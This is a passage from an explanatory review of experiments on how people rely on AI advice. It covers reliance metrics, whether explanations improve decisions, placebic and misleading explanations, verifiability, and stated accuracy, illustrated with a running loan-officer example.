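Their baseline is the higher score from two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it, which here is 80. Their benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to earn a reward. If the information is good enough to identify the right answer every time, the benchmark is 90. The 10-point difference is the most the officer and the tool could gain by working together.

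A decision-maker who scores 90 follows the tool in 30 of the 40 disagreements. The officer follows it in 27, so by this definition she underrelies, even though she accepted 16 of the tool's 20 mistakes. Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definition leads to contradictions in this situation, where people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They seem to have followed the AI too little, yet many of their errors come from accepting its wrong recommendations.

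To resolve this, Guo and colleagues calculate the score of a rational decision-maker who must follow the tool exactly as often as the officer did. She would use her 27 acceptances on cases where the tool was right, miss the other 3, and keep all 10 of the officer's own right answers, for a score of 50 + 27 + 10 = 87. The 3 points between 90 and 87 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. The 12 points between 87 and the officer's actual 75 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the possible gain of 10, giving 0.3 and 1.2.

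The two losses are not independent, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a change aimed at one will probably affect the other. If the officer accepted all of the tool's advice, her discrimination loss would disappear and her reliance loss would rise to 10 points, leaving her 5 points better off than she is now. A general instruction to trust the tool more could therefore help her, even though her losses seem to show that she needs help telling good advice from bad instead.

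A reanalysis of three earlier experiments included one by Lai and Tan from 2019, in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. In every condition, participants did worse than they would have by always following the AI, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained very little by consulting the human answers. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

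In another study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI of about their own ability. They suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but this lowered their performance only a little, and most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

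The remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, helps show whether asking for a first answer changes the behaviour under study. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, and some had to make a prediction before seeing the AI's. Those who did had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Recording a first answer thus seems to have changed how often people followed the AI, without making them better at choosing when to follow it.

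The benchmark is hard to estimate because, if every case is different, nobody can observe how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues used an upper limit that in effect gives the rational decision-maker hindsight, like the 90 in the officer's example. They checked their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases. Their approach also works only when the final answer has to be either the person's or the AI's.

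### Can these experiments show that people are biased?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) apply the same reasoning to experiments more broadly in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, which appeared in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. Taking an umbrella because the forecast gave a high chance of rain is not a bad decision, even if it stays dry. Researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out a better one. The participant must know the options, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the probabilities to judge which option is best.

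In their hypothetical example, 500 study participants decide whether to book flights. They know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they lose 50 cents for each wrong decision. They see the AI's confidence but aren't told how often flights are late. Participants who see explanations follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

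An accuracy of 80% can mean very different things. If 20 flights in 100 are late, and the AI predicts 20 delays and gets half of them right, its accuracy is 80%, but a predicted delay is correct only half the time. If 50 flights are late, and it predicts 50 delays and gets 40 right, its accuracy is still 80%, but a predicted delay is correct 80% of the time. The AI's confidence score doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because participants can't tell whether it accounts for which answer the AI gave. So they don't know whether to follow a predicted delay, and the researchers can't fault them for guessing.

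Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Thirty-nine used tasks with a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. In 25, the researchers judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants. Newer studies may do better, but many of the field's best-known findings come from this period.

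One answer to this criticism is that participants bring their own knowledge; people who have flown, for example, have some idea how often flights are late. Hullman and colleagues reply that the experiment then also tests whether participants' beliefs match the researchers' data. They suggest asking people for their own prediction first and treating it as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do. Another objection is that nobody reasons like a perfect statistician. Hullman and colleagues agree, and use the rational decision-maker only as a standard to measure people against.

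They also concede that an underspecified experiment can still show cause and effect. If researchers randomly assign some people to see explanations, and those people accept more wrong advice than the others, the explanations caused the increase. That is often what a designer most needs to know, since a bank loses money on a bad loan whether or not the loan officer could have known better. But the remedy depends on why the officer accepted the wrong advice. If nothing on the screen could have warned her, the designer has to give her better information, because telling her to be more careful won't help.

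Benk and Sokol extend their criticism of trust calibration to this standard. They argue that it suits only what decision theorists call small-world problems, in which someone can list all the options and possible outcomes in advance. Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply it to other problems. If researchers treat every study without a defined payoff as merely descriptive, Benk and Sokol say, they rule out the decisions that matter most. Their argument is a good reason not to use the rational benchmark as a general test of decisions made with AI. But it does not apply to the 39 experiments, because their researchers had already scored people against known answers.

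## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Experiments have found that, on average, explanations make little difference to the accuracy of people's decisions, and some have found that they make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. Many designers hope that explanations will let people catch a model's errors. For example, a loan officer might see that a model refused a loan because of missed payments that were really a bank error. But someone who sees how a model reached its answer may also find the answer more convincing and check it less.

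### A price formula that people could see

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018; final version 2021) had 3,800 online workers estimate apartment prices with help from a model. The model was a formula that added up contributions from an apartment's features. One version used only the number of bathrooms, worth $350,000 each, and the floor area, worth $1,000 per square foot. Another used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the price it produced. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference in their estimates came from how the researchers presented the model.

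In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments, learning the real price of each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. Everyone except a comparison group that had no model guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. Yet on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

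The last two apartments tested whether people could correct the formula's mistakes. One, invented for the study, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its prediction was much too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't. The other apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants who could see the formula made larger errors on this one too, and people without any model did best.

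A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, had much the same result. In a third, 1,000 people gave their own estimates for all twelve apartments before hearing about the model, and seeing the formula then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, some were warned that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but this difference largely disappeared among those who got the warning. The researchers suspect that the formula's numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. Seeing the formula did not make people better at correcting the model in any of the four experiments.

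The researchers, however, had used the formula to find the flaw. They saw how much weight it gave to bathrooms and chose apartments that would expose the flaw. A transparent model can therefore help a developer or an auditor who has time to study it, even if it doesn't help someone pricing one apartment after another.

### Explanations from an AI no better than its users

In the apartment task, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so they had limited room to improve on it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) found the same pattern in earlier studies that seemed to show the value of explanations. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that provided explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

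Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and AI achieve complementary performance, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. To give both a chance to contribute, they picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions right. The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each group. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which was more than they could get by always copying the AI.

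Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its level of confidence. Some also saw an explanation. In the explanations for the reviews, a program usually highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument for the AI's answer.

People and AI together did better than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations didn't add to the gain. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When they also saw highlighted words, they scored 88%, and the one-point difference could be due to chance. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than highlights chosen by a program, although more participants found the person's highlights useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews).

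These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to agree with it in both cases. But on the book reviews, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer explained did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers think this may be because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task and learned to rely on it less.

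The researchers also tried presenting the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. As they had hoped, participants agreed with those recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because they still had to work out the right answer themselves.

This was a demanding test because the explanations had to add to the benefit of a confidence score that people already found useful. It also measured only accuracy, though some participants said the highlights let them read faster, which would matter to a loan officer with many files to review.

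### Better than what?

Whether an explanation counts as a success depends on what the result is compared with. The loan officer in the earlier example scored 60 alone and 75 with the tool, while the tool alone scored 80. If adding explanations raised her score to 76, she would do 16 points better than she does alone, 1 point better than with only the tool's answer, and 4 points worse than the tool alone. A company selling the tool could truthfully advertise the 16-point gain, even though the explanations added only 1 point.

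Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, cover these comparisons. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) draws on nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) draws on 27. Both cover tasks in which people sort cases into categories. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It draws on 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, with and without explanations, published between January 2020 and June 2023.

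All three report Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, for example, the rise from 82% to 89% is a g of about 1. The table gives the pooled values of g, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Officer | Schemmer and colleagues | Haag | Vaccaro and colleagues |
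|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI help against person alone | 76 against 60 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| Person with AI and explanation against person with AI only | 76 against 75 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | Not pooled |
| Person with AI help against the better of the two alone | 76 against 80 | Not pooled | Not pooled | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |

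The middle row isolates the effect of explanations. On the beer reviews, a difference of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point. Haag had enough data to distinguish the average from zero and Schemmer and colleagues did not, but their estimates are almost the same. This similarity is reassuring because Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part of ordinary AI help.

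Even half a point may be an overestimate. Haag rated 33 studies for the risk that flaws had biased their results. Common flaws included not describing how people were assigned to groups, excluding participants afterwards, and not publishing an analysis plan in advance. Explanations added 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. This problem does not affect the top row of the table, because the low-risk studies found a larger benefit over no help than the others did.

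Even if the average effect is near zero, explanations could help a lot in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. Haag's larger collection of studies suggests less variation, since most of the differences between studies disappeared after Haag removed five unusual results, while the average stayed at about 0.10. So a designer who adds a typical explanation to a typical classification task should expect a very small effect.

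Haag also did not find that one type of explanation works better than another. Feature attribution added 0.11, example-based explanations 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could be due to chance. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so the three types may still differ, with too few studies to show it. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

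### When people and AI beat either alone

The bottom row of the table matters most to an organisation that could let the AI decide by itself. On average, people using AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the top row is more relevant where the law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision. They also found signs that researchers are more likely to publish studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 in the top row may be too high.

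The result in the bottom row depends heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI had the same accuracy both times:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
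|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Whatever the reason, the average of −0.23 partly depends on which tasks researchers chose. The average also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 for choices between fixed options, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes, and 0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. The estimate for creation tasks came from only 34 effect sizes, and its confidence interval included zero.

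Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. On its own, this is weaker evidence than Haag's, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared results with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants, while Haag compared groups within the same experiment. But the two methods have different weaknesses, and neither showed more than a slight benefit.

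### Explanations with outcome feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers should spend less effort on explanations and more on questions such as how to divide a task between a person and an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they argue that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how to use the explanations.

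A later review of the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis found that the typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned which answers were correct. An explanation might show a loan officer that the tool relied on missed payments, but she can't learn whether the tool tends to be right when it relies on missed payments unless she finds out whether the loans were repaid.

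Ten of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback during the main task. Berger and colleagues compared their results with the others, again measuring people and AI together against the better of the two alone:

| Conditions with explanations | Estimate | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

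The first estimate is clearly negative. The second is positive, but its interval includes zero, so the combination may have had no advantage. The estimated difference between them is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

These results are correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the experiments with feedback may explain why they did better. The 24 effect sizes come from only four papers, according to Berger and colleagues' supplement. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate, which alone could have made it easier for them to do better together. When Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis, controlling for other features of the experiments one at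 a time, the direction of the effect stayed the same in all 12 versions. This makes a simple alternative explanation less likely, but four papers are too few to rule one out.

The figure of 0.30 also doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because it compares people who saw them with the better of the person or the AI alone, not with people who saw only the AI's answer. When Bansal and colleagues made the second comparison, participants who had feedback after every question outperformed the AI, but they did just as well seeing only its answers as they did with explanations added. In Schemmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, the most negative effect of adding explanations came from another of the four papers, by Alufaisan and colleagues. Feedback therefore doesn't guarantee that explanations will help.

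Berger and colleagues reasonably reply that most papers report only an average over all cases. If people learn as they go, that average includes the early cases, before they have learned anything, and so understates how well they end up doing. In three experiments with data on each case, participants did learn to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. An experiment could settle the question by randomly giving people explanations, feedback, both or neither, and then testing them on later cases.

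Even if the combination works, many workplaces can't easily provide it. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and gets no feedback on refusals. Berger and colleagues warn that people learn less from delayed or unreliable feedback. A bank could instead train its officers on old loans with known outcomes. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants practised this way on ten ordinary apartments, and those who could see the formula were still worse than the others at correcting it when an unusual apartment came up.

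## Why do explanations fail to expose errors, and when do they succeed?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations help so little on average. Suppose the explanation shows the loan officer that the tool counted missed payments that were really a bank error, but she follows its recommendation anyway. Seeing any explanation at all may have reassured her, looking up the payments may have taken too long, or she may have had no way to check them. In other cases, the explanation may misdescribe what the model did or contain nothing that could improve her decision. These problems call for different remedies. For example, making checks faster won't help if she has no way to check the payments.

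### Reassurance from empty explanations

In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request and 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

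Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether software can have the same effect. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. She disliked salad and preferred to avoid it if that didn't affect the result too much, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but are meant to add no information, such as that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The other ten saw real explanations, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty.

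Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. The median rating of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, on a five-point scale, was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones.

Each group had only ten people, all with a background in IT. The placebic text also promised the best result to anyone who followed the recommendation, which is relevant to someone deciding whether to overrule the mother's taste. The salad wasn't a mistake, so the experiment can't show that empty explanations hide errors.

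Explanations can evidently put people off if they look wrong, which counts against a simple version of this account. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition, and random ones lowered it for a moderately accurate model. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people judge whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

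People may still fail to notice that a sensible-looking explanation is empty. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics with either empty, or "placebic", explanations ("This move is the most advantageous") or actionable ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). In a larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), the same researchers had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation as equally satisfying. But in a later test without help, those who had seen actionable explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen placebic ones, and earned larger bonuses than either of the other two groups. Researchers therefore can't tell from satisfaction ratings whether an explanation has taught people anything.

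### When checking costs too much

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they would gain by catching a mistake. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking easier, because reading an explanation of a passage took about as long as reading the passage itself.

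Five studies with 731 people tested this. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the studies, the suggestion was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were alone. The explanation was usually a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
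|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right...") | 340 | More overreliance with written directions, in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | No overreliance when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
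| How much pay people would give up to see the path | 76 | They gave up more for a path in harder mazes, and more for highlights than for written directions |

(Some participants count towards more than one of the first three studies.)

These results fit the theory well. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so highlighting the path saves little work. In a maze of 50 by 50 squares, following the highlighted path is far quicker than searching for the exit, and it also made people more accurate. The bonus shows that the same people will check more when checking earns them money.

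The result with blue paths comes from only 15 people, and the explanations were unusually good because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed them so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* adds that the studies measured only overreliance and didn't compare people's answers with what they would have chosen without the AI. A bigger problem for the loan officer is that a list of important features contains no such visible mistake, so she could study it closely and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

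### Explanations that let people check the answer

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,633 is a prime number. It answers no, and explains that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but multiplying them takes less than a minute and settles the question. The person doesn't need to know how reliable the AI usually is or how it found the factors.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they let users verify the AI's answer. They compare a highlighted path through a maze to the certificates that computer scientists use for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With such an explanation, even an AI that is worse than its user can be helpful, because the user can accept the answers that pass the check and work only on the rest.

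To support this, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, including mazes and trivia questions. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five of these tasks, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people seemed to do as well with just the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public, so the evidence is weaker than if someone had classified them without knowing how the experiments turned out.

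Whether an explanation allows verification depends on the question as well as the format. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Highlighting words in a text can work very well or very badly. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can answer the question of where Einstein was born. But if a film review praises the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible, an AI that wrongly labels the review positive can highlight the praise, and the highlights will look convincing.

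Nobody can know in advance whether a borrower will default, so no explanation can prove a loan recommendation right. A designer could still make parts of the explanation checkable. If the words "two missed payments" linked to the bank's records, the officer in the example could discover the error.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

A faithful explanation matches what the model does, while a plausible one makes sense to the person reading it. A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can hide a serious flaw in a model.

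Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that an explanation can hide a model's flaws. Their model predicted whether defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail, and it used race and gender, which law students had said it should not. The researchers wrote a set of simple rules that matched the model's predictions 98.2% of the time but used factors such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead of race and gender. They then showed 41 law students either the model itself or one of three explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw the misleading rules. The difference is large, though each group had only about ten people.

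An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still name the wrong feature. The proof uses two features that are always equal: *x*₁, which people consider acceptable, and *x*₂, which they consider unacceptable. The model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ ≥ 0, but according to the explanation, it does so whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0. Real features are rarely identical, but several together may reveal a person's race almost as well as an identical feature would. A test that only compares an explanation's predictions with the model's therefore can't establish that the explanation is faithful.

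One might conclude that faithful explanations would solve the problem. The price formula in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments is a counterexample, because it was the model itself and so was completely faithful, yet people who saw it were no better at correcting the model's mistakes. Fok and Weld describe several ways in which this can happen:

- A model can make a mistake for a believable reason, as with the film review.
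- It can be right for a bad reason, so that someone who spots the bad reason rejects a correct answer.
- A full list of a large model's weights would be faithful but too long for anyone to use.

Conversely, an unfaithful explanation can be useful. The multiplication 89 × 97 proves that 8,633 isn't prime even if the AI arrived at its answer by some other route. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability when someone has a single decision to make. It matters more to a person deciding whether to deploy a model, like the law students. (Whether the written reasoning of LLMs is faithful is a separate question.)

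Expertise does not reliably protect people from misleading explanations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) found that laypeople's trust tended to depend on how faithful an explanation was to the model, and experts' trust on how well it agreed with what they already knew. An expert who judges explanations this way could trust a model because its explanation gives familiar reasons, even if the model never used them.

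### How much could an explanation add?

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the decision instead of the explanation. As in Guo's earlier work on reliance, the benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person with the same information, which is the upper limit on what any explanation could achieve.

One of their examples is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy on a patient who has the disease, 0 for a biopsy on one who doesn't, and 0.5 for not ordering one. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor has no information about individual patients, the best available average score is 0.5, from ordering no biopsies. Ordering one for everyone would score 0.4.

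Now suppose that X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, and that 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. A rational doctor orders biopsies only for the first group and scores (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. In general, if *X* is the information about each case, *s* the true state and *u* the score for taking action *a*, the calculation is

value = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, s) | X) ] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

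Here the value is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so no explanation of the X-rays can give the doctor more than 0.1 over making the same choice for every patient.

They also prove that a rational doctor who has the X-ray and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from the two. The explanation is what economists call a garbling, meaning that it can lose information but can't add any. Designers who expect an explanation to help are therefore assuming that people overlook something in the case itself. People often do, as the officer who missed a bank error illustrates.

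The last step before testing an explanation is to find out what people already know. Researchers record people's decisions without the explanation and calculate the best score a rational agent could get from those decisions alone. If the doctors' decisions already contain enough information to score 0.58, an explanation can add at most 0.02. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman recommends making both calculations first, so that if an experiment finds no effect, researchers can tell whether the explanation or the task was responsible for the result.

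Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this method to two older experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own decisions, which fits their negligible effect on accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people's own decisions contained little information, and explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The method would have predicted this difference, though the researchers applied it only after the experiments were done. It is better at ruling out tasks than at choosing between explanations, because the limit on how much an explanation can help is the same for every explanation of the same case.

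A reader of Hullman's post raised a different objection. If a loan officer learns that an AI rejected an applicant because being transgender made their job less secure, she might approve the loan in response. If the score for her decision counts only repayment, the explanation may have made the decision worse, but she would say that the score leaves out something important. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases like this.

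### Where the accounts disagree

In the maze study, Vasconcelos and colleagues did not find that people accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with no explanation, which suggests that not every explanation reassures people. The hotel review experiment suggests that even a meaningless one can. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for words chosen by a feature attribution method, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights can't help anyone verify an answer, but they could have raised scores by making people follow the AI, which was much more accurate than they were. One possible reason for the different results is that people look to an explanation for reassurance mainly when they can't judge the answer themselves.

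Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people in that position. They gave high school graduates physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam, along with an LLM's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and participants earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly. The share of wrong answers each group accepted can be calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

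| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. The full reasoning and the one-sided argument did make people accept more answers, but most of the additional answers were right. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by two to five points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. People who saw the full reasoning were also correct just as often as people who saw both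 sides, but the two groups made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, which would matter where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

The proof that explanations add nothing for a rational user applies only if the user can see all of the model's inputs. An explanation could be more informative when some inputs are hidden. But in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values increased reliance only when people could see all the inputs. When key inputs were hidden, people relied on the AI in most cases, whether or not they saw an explanation. The theory concerns how good decisions are, not how often people follow the AI, so this result doesn't refute it. But it suggests that people who lack information may defer to the AI, leaving an explanation little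 chance to change what they do.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also reject the idea that an explanation must be verifiable to be useful. A warning that a model is unreliable doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, but it can prompt people to use their own knowledge. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious flaw, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung, but they expect such cases to be rare because most mistakes have a believable explanation.

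## What else can an interface do to calibrate reliance?

Besides explaining an AI's answers, designers can tell users how accurate it is, warn them when it is unsure, or make them think before they see its advice. Liao finds that features for reducing overreliance often work poorly and sometimes backfire. One reason is that changing how often users follow the AI is easier than helping them follow it in the right cases.

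### Stated accuracy

The simplest option is to display a sentence such as "This tool was right in 90% of past cases." Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether people act on such a figure. In their first experiment, 1,994 online workers read descriptions of 40 speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each answer, they saw a model's prediction and could change their own. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others were told it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%.

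People who were given no accuracy figure for the model ended up agreeing with it on about 75% of the dates. A figure of 60% or 70% made no clear difference, and a figure of 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%. Halfway through, participants learned how well they had done and that the model had got 80% right. After that, the stated figure accounted for about 1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

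In another experiment, with 1,042 people, the researchers varied how well the model did on the first 20 dates. People who had seen it do well followed it more on the next 20, where its predictions were the same for everyone. But 20 cases are weak evidence of a model's accuracy. A tool that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 14 or fewer out of 20 right about one time in five.

Stating the system's accuracy didn't help in an experiment on loans. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) had 281 people judge ten loan applications with a system that got seven right. People who saw only its recommendations scored 54%, and people who also read that it was 75% accurate scored 55%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group read the stated accuracy and an analogy comparing it to the accuracy of a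 weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the efficacy of a vaccine. They scored 48%. Some of them knew nothing about French trains, and one distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system too.

Most of these participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. He and colleagues suspect that participants overestimated their own skill, which would explain why a clearer figure for the system's accuracy didn't help. People compare the AI's chance of being right with their own, and the figure covers only the AI's. A designer could show users their own record next to the tool's, as the screen halfway through the dating experiment did. Yin and colleagues found signs that people trusted the model more after seeing that it had beaten them, unless it had done much worse than its stated accuracy.

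The figure is the same for every case, so users can't tell from it which recommendations are wrong, even if they believe it. At best, it helps someone like the loan officer, who scores 60 alone, see that she should usually follow a tool that scores 80.

### Confidence for each case

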